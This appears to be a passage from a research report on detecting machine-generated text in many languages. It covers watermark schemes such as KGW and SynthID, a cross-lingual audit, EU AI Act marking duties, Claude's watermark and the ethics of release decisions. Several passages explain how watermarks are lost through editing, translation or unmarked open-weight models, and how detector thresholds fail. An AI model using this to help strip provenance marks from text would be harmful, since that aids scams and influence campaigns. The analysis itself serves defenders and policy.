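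If detectors respond to patterns in a model's writing, rewriting the text with a second model may just add that model's patterns. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) tested five trained detectors on English answers from two question-and-answer collections, before and after a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rewrote them. Light rewriting raised AUROC in nine of the ten cases. For a detector based on the language model BERT, it rose from 0.953 to 0.995 on one collection. The paper's text reports an increase in all ten cases, but its results show a fall from 0.990 to 0.951 for a detector based on DistilBERT. Heavier rewriting lowered AUROC below the level for the original answers in eight cases, so the results don't show that detectors withstand rewriting in general.

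Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, report a similar effect, with weaker evidence. They asked Mistral 7B to make English machine texts sound more human and measured verb diversity, the number of different verbs divided by the total number of verbs. It rose from 0.77 to 0.92, further from the human value of 0.57, and their detector still flagged 95% of the texts. But the rewritten texts averaged only 18 verbs, against 62 in the human texts, and shorter texts repeat fewer verbs. The detector's average score also fell slightly, which contradicts the paper's claim that the texts became easier to detect. The same detector flagged 76% of human texts at its default threshold, so the 95% is weak evidence that it can tell machine texts from human ones.

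### What counts as machine-generated text

How close M is to H also depends on which texts people include in M. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) show that researchers disagree about this. One definition they quote, by Crothers and colleagues, covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a letter in which a program had corrected two commas. Another, by Wu and colleagues, requires the generated text to be cohesive, grammatical and pertinent. Taken literally, this would exclude much of what models write in languages they handle badly.

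A broad definition of machine text can make detection look impossible even if generation hasn't improved. Suppose half of the "machine" texts are human texts with a few corrected commas, statistically indistinguishable from other human texts. The total variation distance (TV) between "machine" and human texts is then at most 0.5, so AUROC can't exceed 0.875, and at a 1% false positive rate no detector can flag more than 51% of the "machine" texts. Counting only text whose wording comes mainly from a model, and treating mixed text separately, avoids this problem but still leaves borderline cases, such as a paragraph that a person and a model have revised in turns.

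Geng and Poibeau also argue that detectors target only a subset of what models can write, mostly the output of common and direct prompts. A high score on such output is weak evidence about TV for all the text people produce with models. Human writing is changing too. Geng and Poibeau cite studies that found traces of models' vocabulary in how people speak, and they expect the gap between human and machine text to narrow further but not to disappear. Human texts from before ChatGPT may therefore become less reliable for estimating false positives on current writing.

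### Sounding human and being statistically close

Readers notice meaning, tone and a few conspicuous habits. TV reflects every difference between human and machine text, including ones no reader would notice, such as a slightly higher frequency of a common conjunction. Better instructions made machine texts harder for skilled readers to recognise but may have hardly changed TV. In the Japanese web survey, a statistical analysis distinguished human and machine texts that readers could not tell apart.

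A text can also score low on a detector but seem odd to a human reader. Anand and colleagues had to filter out degenerate base-model texts before their comparison, which suggests that base models sometimes produce text a reader would quickly recognise as odd. Researchers therefore can't reliably infer from a test with human readers that detection is approaching its mathematical limit, or from a low detector score that a text would fool anyone.

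Detection in low-resource languages is probably far from that limit. The English-trained detectors failed on Kazakh because they lacked suitable training data; a detector trained on Kazakh could separate most of the same texts. Models also tend to write less naturally in such languages, which should keep TV high for now. TV may be small in narrow genres where a model has trained on most of the available text, perhaps including Vietnamese Wikipedia, although the readers' near-chance accuracy there does not by itself show this.

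Measuring the distance between human and machine text requires reliable human text, which is scarce in these languages. Even Ozaman's human Kazakh passages included some that read like machine translation. When machine translations end up in the human sample, the two kinds of text look more alike than they are, and a detector trained on that sample learns to classify translated text as human.

It is also unclear whether the findings on post-training apply to smaller languages. Milička and colleagues found that a base model, Llama 3.1, came closest to human style in English, but they could not make the same comparison in Czech. In the Norwegian experiment by Samuel and colleagues, leaving out machine-translated training answers made a model more fluent, but it is unknown whether this also makes the text harder to detect. An easy test would be to run a detector trained on Norwegian on the output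 of both versions of the model.

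## Marking text at the source: watermarks across languages and the duty to use them

A watermark can work even if machine text otherwise resembles human writing, because the company that runs the model builds a secret pattern into the model's word choices. Since August 2026, EU law has required providers of text generators to mark most of their output. Watermarks therefore now appear in products that people use in dozens of languages, although most of the research on them used English.

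### Counting green tokens

The best-known design is the green-list watermark. In the scheme called KGW, after its inventors Kirchenbauer, Geiping, Wen and colleagues, the software repeats four steps for every token:

1. It combines the secret key with the preceding token or tokens to seed a random number generator. The same key and tokens always give the same seed.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens (often half), and a red list.
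3. The software adds a bias δ to the model's score for every green token. Because probabilities depend on the exponential of these scores, the bias multiplies the odds of a green token by e<sup>δ</sup>.
4. It draws a token at random, as usual, and then makes a new split for the next position.

The detector doesn't need the model. With the key and the vocabulary, it can reconstruct every split and count the green tokens, G, among the n tokens of a text. A person who knows nothing about the lists will use about γn green tokens. The z-score measures how far the count exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

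z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the green tokens hold half of the probability at each step. A bias of 0.62 raises their share to 65%, so a text of 200 tokens contains about 130 green ones instead of 100. The z-score is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, which an unmarked text would reach by chance about once in 90,000 cases. If editing then halves the excess to 15 tokens, z drops to about 2.1, which one unmarked text in 59 would reach.

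A platform can't simply lower its threshold to catch edited texts, because it would then wrongly flag about 17,000 of every million human posts instead of about 11.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. With 65% green tokens, z equals 0.3√n, so a 50-token comment scores only 2.1, but ten such comments from one account together score 6.7. The edited text in the example would need 800 tokens to reach 4.2 again.

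The pattern is weak wherever the model has little choice. If the model is 99% certain of a red token, a bias of 0.62 only reduces that to 98%. Repetition is also a problem because the formula assumes that each token is an independent trial, but a repeated phrase gets the same colours every time. A human text full of stock phrases can therefore collect many green tokens by luck.

### SynthID's tournaments

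SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, changes how the software draws tokens from the model's probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. At each step, the software draws a set of candidate tokens, in which the same token can occur several times. It uses the key and the last few tokens to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1. It then compares the candidates in pairs, keeping a 1 over a 0 and breaking ties at random. The winners receive new numbers and are paired again until one token remains, which becomes the output. The detector recalculates the numbers and averages them over all rounds and tokens. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

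This hardly affects the wording, as a single round shows. Suppose the model would continue "The soup was" with "hot" 60% of the time and "warm" 40% of the time. The software draws two candidates, which differ 48% of the time.

| Numbers from the key | How often this happens | Chance that "hot" wins |
|---|---|---|
| "hot" 1, "warm" 0 | 25% | 84% |
| "hot" 0, "warm" 1 | 25% | 36% |
| Both the same | 50% | 60% |

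Averaged over all cases, "hot" still wins 60% of the time, so researchers call such schemes distortion-free. But the winning token carries a 1 in 62% of cases instead of 50%, and the detector measures this surplus. If the model were 98% certain of "hot", the winning token would carry a 1 in only 51% of cases. SynthID, like a green list, is therefore weak on text with few real choices.

### Six watermarks in eleven languages

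Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, tested whether watermarks work equally well across languages. They ran six schemes on three fairly small open-weight models (Mistral-NeMo-12B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B) in English, Dutch, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese, Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Three of the schemes (KGW, Unigram and XSIR) use green lists, and the other three (SynthID, EXPEdit and DIP) are distortion-free.

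The researchers tested a base and a post-trained version of each model. The base models continued sentences that translators had put into all eleven languages, while the post-trained ones answered prompts written by native speakers. For every combination, the researchers generated 500 watermarked and 500 unwatermarked texts of at most 200 tokens from the same prompts, about 200,000 pairs in total.

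The researchers set each threshold so that no more than 1% of unmarked texts exceeded it. They tested a single threshold for all languages, as a company with one detector would use, and a separate threshold for each language. The table shows the published detection rates averaged over the three models.

| Scheme | Base, shared threshold | Base, separate thresholds | Post-trained, shared threshold | Post-trained, separate thresholds | Post-trained, AUROC |
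|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID | 100% | 100% | 82% | 81% | 0.98 |
| KGW | 98% | 98% | 57% | 59% | 0.94 |
| EXPEdit | 100% | 100% | 43% | 45% | 0.79 |
| DIP | 96% | 96% | 39% | 40% | 0.89 |
| Unigram | 59% | 91% | 30% | 41% | 0.90 |
| XSIR | 59% | 82% | 13% | 24% | 0.83 |

Four of the six schemes did very well with base models, but people mostly use post-trained ones. With those, the average detection rate at the shared threshold was below 70% in 16 of 18 combinations of scheme and model. The exceptions were SynthID on Mistral (91%) and on Qwen (94%). SynthID on Gemma reached only 60%, so its detection rate on a commercial model is hard to predict from these results.

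The test used only short texts, and most schemes should do better on full articles. The unmarked texts also came from models, so the test did not measure how often the schemes would flag human writing.

### A bad threshold or a missing signal

A low detection rate can mean that the threshold is set wrongly, as with the altered Hindi texts in IndicDetect, or that there is too little signal for any threshold to work. Nemecek and colleagues use AUROC to distinguish these cases.

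The clearest example is Unigram on the Gemma base model. At the shared threshold it detected no watermarked text in any language, although its AUROC was 0.99. Some unmarked texts had drifted out of the prompt's language and scored very high, which raised the threshold to 14.1. Removing such texts lowered the threshold to 4.5 and raised the detection rate to 99%. Without this filtering, separate thresholds for each language worked in nine languages but left the detection rate at zero in Hindi and Vietnamese. Anyone who calibrates a watermark detector should therefore check that the calibration texts are in the right language.

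The researchers also attribute the drop with post-trained models mostly to thresholds, but their figures don't support this well. Except for Unigram and XSIR, using separate thresholds raised the average detection rate by only about one percentage point. AUROC stayed above 0.5 almost everywhere, but this shows only that some signal remained. DIP on Gemma had an AUROC of 0.82, which is far too low for reliable detection at 1% false positives.

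They attribute the drop to higher entropy, meaning that the post-trained models spread probability more evenly over possible tokens. That explanation is odd, since a more even spread gives a watermark more choices to steer. Post-training often concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which would explain the drop more simply. But the prompts changed along with the models, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of post-training.

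### Which languages do worse

No language had the lowest detection rate in every test, and English did not always have the highest. XSIR on the Qwen base model detected 82% of marked texts in Hindi and 17% in English. With post-trained models, detection rates differed widely between languages even for good schemes. KGW on Mistral detected 63% on average, but 39% in its worst language.

Nemecek and colleagues conclude that the gaps follow language families. About 88–89% of the variation in detection rates was between families rather than within them. Chance alone would give about 70%, because six of the eight families in the test contain only one language. The excess is statistically significant, but it depends on the other two families, one with English and Dutch and the other with French, Spanish and Portuguese. The result is therefore little evidence of whether, for example, a test in Turkish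 would predict the detection rate in Kazakh.

For a new language, it is more useful to know that detection with several schemes was better where the model kept to the language of the prompt. Post-trained Mistral stayed in Hindi in only 52% of its unwatermarked answers. Larger models usually stay in the right language more reliably, so the gaps in detection between languages might shrink with size. A pilot with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen base model did not confirm this, as the detection rate in the worst language fell by about one point.

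None of the eleven is a low-resource language, so the results don't show how a watermark performs in Amharic or Guarani.

### The cost in quality

A watermark can also make text worse, and the size of the effect may differ between languages. Nemecek and colleagues compared watermarked and unwatermarked texts in three ways: how similar the two collections were overall, how well each pair matched in meaning, and how predictable the texts were to another language model. With base models, SynthID and EXPEdit changed the text most on all three measures, although both are distortion-free in theory. English never ranked last for quality, while Arabic, Hindi, Turkish, Vietnamese and Japanese each ranked last in at least four settings.

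For the green-list schemes, the damage was related to token splitting. A watermark has more chances to alter a sentence that is split into more tokens, so the same watermark changes a Hindi sentence more than an English one. A bigger model with the same vocabulary would not remove this cause, though overall quality did improve in the 72-billion-parameter pilot.

Anthropic and Google report no loss of quality from watermarking. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Google served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. Human raters who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. Anthropic says its own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

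These results can be compatible with the audit. SynthID preserves the model's probabilities on average over all possible keys, but a company reuses the same key. Similar prompts may then lead to similar wording more often than without the watermark, which changes a collection of texts without making any single answer look worse. The audit found much smaller changes with post-trained models, which are closer to what Gemini users saw. But none of the company results that Anthropic describes is broken down by language, so an average dominated by English could hide a small loss in Hindi.

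### What translation does to the mark

Translation replaces nearly every token of a marked text, so a detector reconstructs the green lists from words the watermarking software never chose and finds about as many green tokens as in unmarked text. Rephrasing in the same language has a similar but smaller effect, since some of the original word sequences survive.

XSIR tries to solve this by giving words with the same meaning in different languages the same colour. Results from Nemecek and colleagues suggest that this design makes the mark harder to detect even before translation. On untranslated text from post-trained models, XSIR had the lowest detection rate of the six schemes. They did not test whether its mark survives translation.

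If the translating system adds its own watermark, that mark does not show who wrote the original. An essay written by a Persian speaker can therefore gain a watermark in translation, and a machine-written essay can lose its watermark if the translating system adds none. Influence operations use models heavily for translation, so whether their text carries a mark depends more on the last system that processed it than on who wrote it.

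### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 as marked, including when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The mark is less reliable on six older models under some settings. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit it to the EU.

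The watermark contains no information about the user. Someone with the key can use it to estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in a text, but not to tell whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. They can't use it to identify text from another company's model, which has a different key.

Anthropic acknowledges several weak points in the watermark. Short texts give too little evidence to detect it, and factual passages and computer code leave few choices of wording in which to place it. If a person asks Claude only to correct grammar, Claude may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. Light editing probably leaves some of the watermark, but replacing every word removes it.

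Claude's translations carry the watermark because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers' releases could end up with an AI signature after Claude has translated or tidied them. A newsroom that rejected every marked press release would reject many that people had written.

Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives a detection rate or a false positive rate for any language. Until such figures appear, an editor who receives a result for a Slovak text can't know how much to trust it.

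### What other companies have announced

Google signed the EU's code of practice on marking in July 2026. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, says Google has been working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI on transparency across platforms. Google's SynthID watermark also covers images, sound and video, so working with Google does not show that a company marks text.

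OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Aleph Alpha have also signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission's list (2026). On 18 November 2026 that section had 103 signatories, and the whole code had 266. Signing commits a company to marking but does not show that a particular product already does it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, xAI and Amazon were not on the list. They must still obey the law where it applies to them, and the European Commission says companies outside the code must show that their own measures are adequate.

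### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The law imposes two separate duties. Article 50(2) requires providers, the organisations that offer an AI system under their own name, to mark generated text in a form that software can read and to make it detectable. Article 50(4) requires deployers, those who use a system professionally, to visibly label generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking.

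The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads these rules, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

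Providers don't have to mark standard editing or changes that leave the substance of a text alone. The Guidelines include grammar correction and AI translation in this exemption. Summaries must be marked, and so must paraphrases that change style, structure and meaning. The table compares these rules with what Anthropic says about Claude, for texts long enough to carry a detectable mark.

| Text | Claude's mark | Must the provider mark it? |
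|---|---|---|
| Claude writes an article | Present | Yes |
| Claude summarises a person's article | Present | Yes |
| Claude translates a person's article | Present | No |
| Claude corrects a person's grammar | Usually too weak to detect | No |
| A system without a watermark translates Claude's article | Probably lost | Not the translation |

Anthropic thus marks more than the Guidelines call for. A competitor could leave translations unmarked, and a foreign campaign that wrote its posts by hand and translated them with that competitor's model would then produce unmarked text. This gap is substantial because models save influence operators the most work on translation.

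### The code and its 200 tokens

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to comply. Independent experts completed it in June 2026. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the member states' AI Board judged it adequate in July.

According to another law firm's summary, Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), most content needs at least two layers of marking, such as a watermark and signed metadata, but plain text needs only a watermark because it can't carry metadata. Providers have to watermark only text of more than 200 tokens.

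The 200-token limit covers different amounts of text in different languages. By Gubler's published token counts for OpenAI's gpt-oss, 200 tokens correspond to about 150 English words, 120 German words and 55 to 90 Czech or Polish words. The duty to watermark therefore applies to shorter texts in Czech than in English. But the later pieces of a long Czech word are often easy to predict, so 200 Czech tokens may carry a weaker watermark than 200 English ones.

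The 200-token limit makes technical sense because short texts give poor evidence. It also exempts much of what abusers send, such as parcel scams by text message and comments under videos, which rarely reach that length. An investigator could pool an account's short comments and look for a mark across all of them, but only if the provider marks short texts voluntarily.

### Labels and the exemption for edited text

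The visible label has a wide exemption. A deployer can leave it out if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and if someone also holds editorial responsibility for the publication. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, the review has to include at least a fact-check. Correcting spelling or having another AI system review the text isn't enough. The exemption no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text.

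The responsible person, organisation or office must be identifiable, with contact details that readers can find easily. Freshfields adds that the code asks deployers to document how their review works, but not to keep a record for each article. An outsider will therefore find it hard to prove that nobody checked a particular text.

Under the exemption, a newsroom can use a model for drafts and summaries without labelling them, provided an editor checks the facts. The provider's invisible mark remains in the text, so finding it later does not show that the newsroom broke the rule. The rules for translations are less clear. The Guidelines exempt translations from marking but give a human-reviewed translation as an example of text that needs no label because of the review. This seems to imply that an unreviewed translation may need a label.

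A covert campaign can easily claim the exemption by inventing an editor, just as the International Burke Institute listed experts who had never heard of it. But because the campaign has to name someone, investigators have a claim to check. The label rule doesn't cover fraud, because the Guidelines treat private correspondence as unpublished. Article 50(1) requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI systems, but a criminal who builds one to pose as a lover will ignore the requirement.

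The AI Act does not require online platforms to look for marks or labels in what their users post. The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks and make them visible, although the largest platforms have separate duties to reduce risks such as disinformation.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, go further by requiring platforms to check for labels. They call for visible labels on some generated text and hidden labels in a file's metadata, but only encourage watermarks. The metadata is lost when someone copies plain text into a message. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark images, video and sound and to offer a free detection tool, but it doesn't cover text. Of the three, only the EU's rules make it necessary in practice to put an invisible mark in the wording.

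### Who can check a text

A watermark helps only people who can test for it. The European Commission's Guidelines say that the means of detection must be available to anyone who may encounter the content. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, says the code requires free tools for the public. For plain text, however, PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, reports that the code restricts watermark detection to specialists because it is less reliable.

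Anthropic's practice fits that reading. It offers its text detector in a private preview to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some companies that must check their own output. Anyone can use its separate tool for files, but a pensioner who wants to know whether a model wrote a letter cannot use the text detector.

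Restricting access to the detector means that fewer untrained people will treat a positive result as proof, and abusers can't easily use it to find out whether a text still carries its watermark. But local newspapers and volunteer fact-checkers, who may be the only ones who read a small language, have to apply first, so they would be wise to register before an election.

Each detector recognises only its own company's key, so a full check requires going to one provider after another. Freshfields reports that the code requires companies to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can do this through a standard interface that forwards requests, a readable label in the content that names the right detector, a shared detector, or something comparable.

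Using more detectors also creates more chances for error. If ten detectors each flag 1% of human texts and their errors are independent, about 10% of human texts will be flagged by at least one. If each detector instead flags one in 90,000, the combined rate is about one in 9,000, but the stricter threshold misses more marked texts. A shared service should therefore publish the error rate for the whole set of detectors in each language.

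### Abusers who use unmarked models

The main objection to watermarks is that the people who most need watching can avoid them. Schemes such as KGW and SynthID add the watermark in the software that draws the tokens, and anyone who runs an open-weight model controls that software. Insikt Group believes the French-language propaganda network ran Llama 3 this way. If so, watermarks would appear in text that students, press officers and translators generate, but not in the network's propaganda.

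EU law closes only part of this gap. The European Commission's Guidelines apply Article 50 to complete open-source systems, such as a chatbot that anyone can download, but not to a model released on its own. They only encourage developers of such models to build in marking. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models while the code was still a draft, but according to Freshfields, the final version softened the rules on model-level marking. Even a strict rule would have limited effect on a foreign operator who already has a copy of a model without marking.

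Supporters can reply that many abusers use commercial services anyway. The Russian and Iranian operators of 2026 used ChatGPT, and so did all 34 scam workers whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI. This evidence partly reflects who collected it, because OpenAI can find abuse of its own service much more easily than abuse of a model on a private computer. Still, the cases show that many abusers choose convenience over secrecy. Some may switch to private models once marks make exposure more likely, but switching takes effort and may mean weaker text.

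The loss from switching is probably largest in small languages. In the round-trip translation test by Skorobogat and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash did nearly twice as well on the low-resource chains as the runner-up, the open-weight Gemma-4-31B. An operator who wants fluent text in such a language therefore has more reason to use a commercial model than an operator who writes in English. Nobody has published a test of the watermarks in these languages.

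Watermarks mainly help outsiders, because a provider investigating its own users already has their prompts and account details. If a newsroom finds the same company's mark in 40 articles published under five names, it has a reason to examine the authors and can ask the provider to look for the account. This is useful even if most campaigns leave no mark.

The absence of a mark, however, is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text. If 60% of machine-written web pages came from services that mark text, and detectors recognised 80% of those, close to SynthID's average in the audit, they would find 48% of all machine-written pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of all web pages are machine-written. At that rate, a page without a detectable mark would still have a 14% chance of being machine-written. If an operator deliberately chose an unmarked model, checking for a mark cannot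 reveal that the page is machine-written.

Watermarks therefore can't stop a determined campaign, but they may still help against careless ones, which make up many of the known cases. The objection is a stronger argument against penalising marked text. If abusers move to unmarked models, a growing share of marked text will come from honest people, including many who write in their own language and use a model to translate. A platform that ranked marked posts lower would disadvantage those people without demoting the unmarked propaganda.

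## Deciding how to publish research on more human-like generation

An operator who wants text without a watermark needs a model that no company supervises, and research teams publish many of the models and methods that improve such text. A team may develop a method for making machine text more natural in several languages to help translators and schools, but fraudsters can use the same method.

The team can decide separately whether to release the paper, the prompts, the generated texts and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Before deciding, the team needs to know who might abuse the method, what they would gain over existing tools, and whether readers and detectors can still recognise the text as machine-written in each language. It also needs a plan for after publication. Two teams faced these decisions in 2019 and reached different conclusions.

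### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-weight version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

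OpenAI used the nine months for tests, some with four outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University hand-picked the most readable news stories that the models had continued and showed them to people. People found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time, and those of both larger versions about 75% of the time. In a later test without hand-picking, the full model did somewhat better than the 774-million one, but the gain was still smaller than that from 355 million to 774 million. Model size affected detection more. A simple classifier's accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest model's text to 74% on the largest model's. With the full model, OpenAI released a stronger detector that was about 95% accurate on that model's text.

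OpenAI also watched forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but few concrete plans, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the launch prompted this talk, which means OpenAI's public warning may have attracted some of the people the company was worried about. They also acknowledge that they could not see what governments or organised criminals were doing, so their finding of minimal misuse is mainly evidence about amateurs.

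Meanwhile, other people reproduced the model. Students at Brown University published a similar one, partly to show that they could. A student in Munich had also planned to publish one but decided against it after talking to other researchers. By November, OpenAI no longer thought secrecy would work, because motivated people could rebuild the model from what it had already published.

Nobody can say whether the delay prevented any abuse, since there was no comparison case. It did give OpenAI time to test each model size on readers and detectors, though only in English. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged release caused debate but still has supporters. It also describes a staged release that failed in 2022, when Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and the weights leaked 12 days later.

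### Grover and the argument for releasing generators

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues argued in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) that releasing a generator helps defenders. Their model, Grover, writes a news article from details such as a headline, a date and the name of a website. Paid raters gave propaganda articles an average trust score of 2.19 out of 3, and 2.42 after Grover had rewritten them.

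The team then trained several detectors on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human ones. A detector built from Grover was 92% accurate, while the best alternative reached 73% in the abstract and 70% in the detailed results. Zellers and colleagues concluded that defenders would have little recourse if generators stayed private. Abusers could build their own, since training the largest Grover had cost only about $25,000, plus $10,000 for data.

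Grover's lead came partly from its size. The detector that scored 92% had 1.5 billion weights, while the alternatives had at most 355 million. Among detectors with roughly 355 million weights, the one built from Grover scored 79.5%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-2 and 68.0% for BERT. Grover had also trained entirely on news, unlike GPT-2.

OpenAI's results weaken the argument further. Its detector built from RoBERTa, which does not generate text in the usual way, worked better than one of the same size built from GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues also replied that a released generator enables misuse as well as defence, and that defences can fail.

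Defenders seem to need a generator's text more than they need the generator itself. In another test by Zellers and colleagues, a detector trained with only 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover was about 78% accurate if its training data also included articles from a smaller Grover, and about 50% accurate if not. A team could therefore help defenders by releasing plenty of labelled text, perhaps with a weaker version of its model.

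The argument for releasing the generator still has some merit, because a fixed collection of texts covers only the genres and settings its makers chose. The accuracy of some of OpenAI's detectors fell to about chance when GPT-2 picked its tokens differently than it had in the detectors' training texts. A defender with access to the generator can produce the missing kinds of text.

Anything a team releases for defence will need upkeep. Macko and colleagues ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on the MultiSocial posts and found an AUROC of 0.35 overall, 0.52 in English and 0.13 in Hungarian. These results are unsurprising because OpenAI built the detector for English and GPT-2, but people still use it. Detectors trained on the MultiSocial posts did far better.

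### Who would gain, and compared with what

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers by skill and resources. This is a good way to start because each group would use different parts of a release. People with few skills benefit most from prompts, which they can paste into any chatbot. People who can program might build the model's weights into a spam tool. State agencies and large criminal groups can hire native speakers or train their own models, so they probably gain least from any one release, though they are also the hardest to observe.

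To estimate what these people would gain, the team can use a procedure that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, designed for the marginal risk of models with public weights:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without the release.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the release would add to the risk.
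5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found that six were incomplete. The studies on spear phishing and disinformation left out existing defences and gave no evidence of marginal risk.

The answer for the same method can differ between languages. A fraudster who writes to Czech companies can already get fluent Czech from a commercial chatbot, and phishing filters work regardless of who wrote the message. A new method therefore adds little in Czech, but more in a language that commercial models write badly. Releasing weights can matter even where commercial models write well, because nobody can then monitor or block the user. The comparison should therefore include a restricted release as well as existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a restricted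 release is safe, since its safeguards can fail too.

The procedure can't settle the decision alone. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it does not weigh benefits against risks or consider the harm of not releasing, and that it misses risks nobody has thought of. It can also understate gradual change. If ten teams in a row each compare their release with the previous one, each may find a negligible change, even though the ten changes together are large. Teams could detect this by also comparing the new method with the tools of two years ago.

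### Testing detection before and after

For each language, the team tests several detectors and native readers on matched texts from the old and new methods. It should report the results separately for each language, because an average over eight languages can hide a sharp drop in detection in one.

Researchers can also miss a problem by testing too few texts. If a detector catches a share T<sub>1</sub> of n old texts and T<sub>2</sub> of n new ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.96 × √[(T<sub>1</sub>(1 − T<sub>1</sub>) + T<sub>2</sub>(1 − T<sub>2</sub>)) / n]. With 300 texts of each kind, the margin for a fall from 90% to 85% is 5.3 points, so the fall is within it. With 1,000 of each, the margin is 2.9 points.

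The team should then retrain the best detector on part of the new text and test it on the rest. If accuracy recovers, the detector was only unfamiliar with the new style, and the team can repair most of the damage by releasing labelled text. If it doesn't recover, publishing the research would weaken detection in a way that defenders can't easily reverse. Accuracy after retraining should count for more in the decision than the initial drop.

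### What the safeguards can do

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement or checklist | Release without any thought about misuse | Some of the authors' and reviewers' time |
| Gated access to data | Casual downloads | Shuts out people without a suitable institution |
| Matching detector | Undetected use of the released method, for a while | Upkeep, and abusers can test their text on it |
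| Labelled texts | Detectors going out of date | The texts may also help someone train a generator |
| Licence with use limits | Use by companies that fear a lawsuit | Legal doubt for honest users |
| Delayed release | Abuse during the delay | Honest users wait, and others may publish first |
| Watermark on by default | Unmarked text from people who keep the default settings | Possibly some quality |

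Little direct evidence shows that any of these measures reduces abuse. Releasing labelled texts has the best support, because many experiments show that detectors improve when they train on the right kind of text. Such data also attracts developers, and at least 36 teams entered *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*.

Conferences rely mostly on authors to report risks. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced broader-impact statements and ethics reviews in 2020, and NeurIPS (2021) announced a checklist that also covers other aspects of responsible research. The current NeurIPS (2026) handbook makes the checklist compulsory but no longer requires a separate section on broader impacts. Under its guidelines, authors should say whether their approach could facilitate fraud or influence political processes, and should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. They should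 also provide enough information to reproduce their results, which can conflict with those safeguards. According to the call for ethics reviewers by NeurIPS (2026), ethics reviews are advisory, and the conference rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violations.

The rules are similar at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where much of the research on generated text appears. Authors who submit through ACL Rolling Review, its shared reviewing system, fill in a checklist on whether they have discussed risks such as disinformation and fake profiles. The suggested safeguards include gated release, published defences and monitoring for misuse. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and a "no" is not grounds for rejection. An ethics section is optional, but the current call for papers allows rejection for misleading answers or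 for failing to address legitimate ethical concerns. Reviewers can refer a paper to an ethics committee or, under ACL's *ethical review recommendations*, reject it on ethical grounds themselves. ACL admits that it lacks the people to do all the ethics reviewing it would like.

ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that conferences would publish the checklist answers with accepted papers, partly in the hope that authors would think harder about them. But ethics review often comes too late to affect a release. Since February 2024, ACL has let authors post papers publicly at any time, so prompts and weights may have been online for months before a reviewer raises a concern. A team that takes the checklist seriously should fill it in before posting anything.

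Access to detection data varies. *MULTITuDEv2* (Simko, Moro and colleagues, 2024) contains 7,992 human-written news texts in 11 languages and 66,089 machine-generated ones. A catalogue lists it under an open licence, CC BY 4.0, but the repository releases the files only to applicants who promise to use them for research and write from the official address of a university or research institution. Access to the MultiSocial files requires the same kind of application. Anyone can download the 900,000 documents in *Open access dataset for machine-generated text detection in Russian* (Gritsay, Grabovoy and Chekhovich, 2023), half of which are machine-generated.

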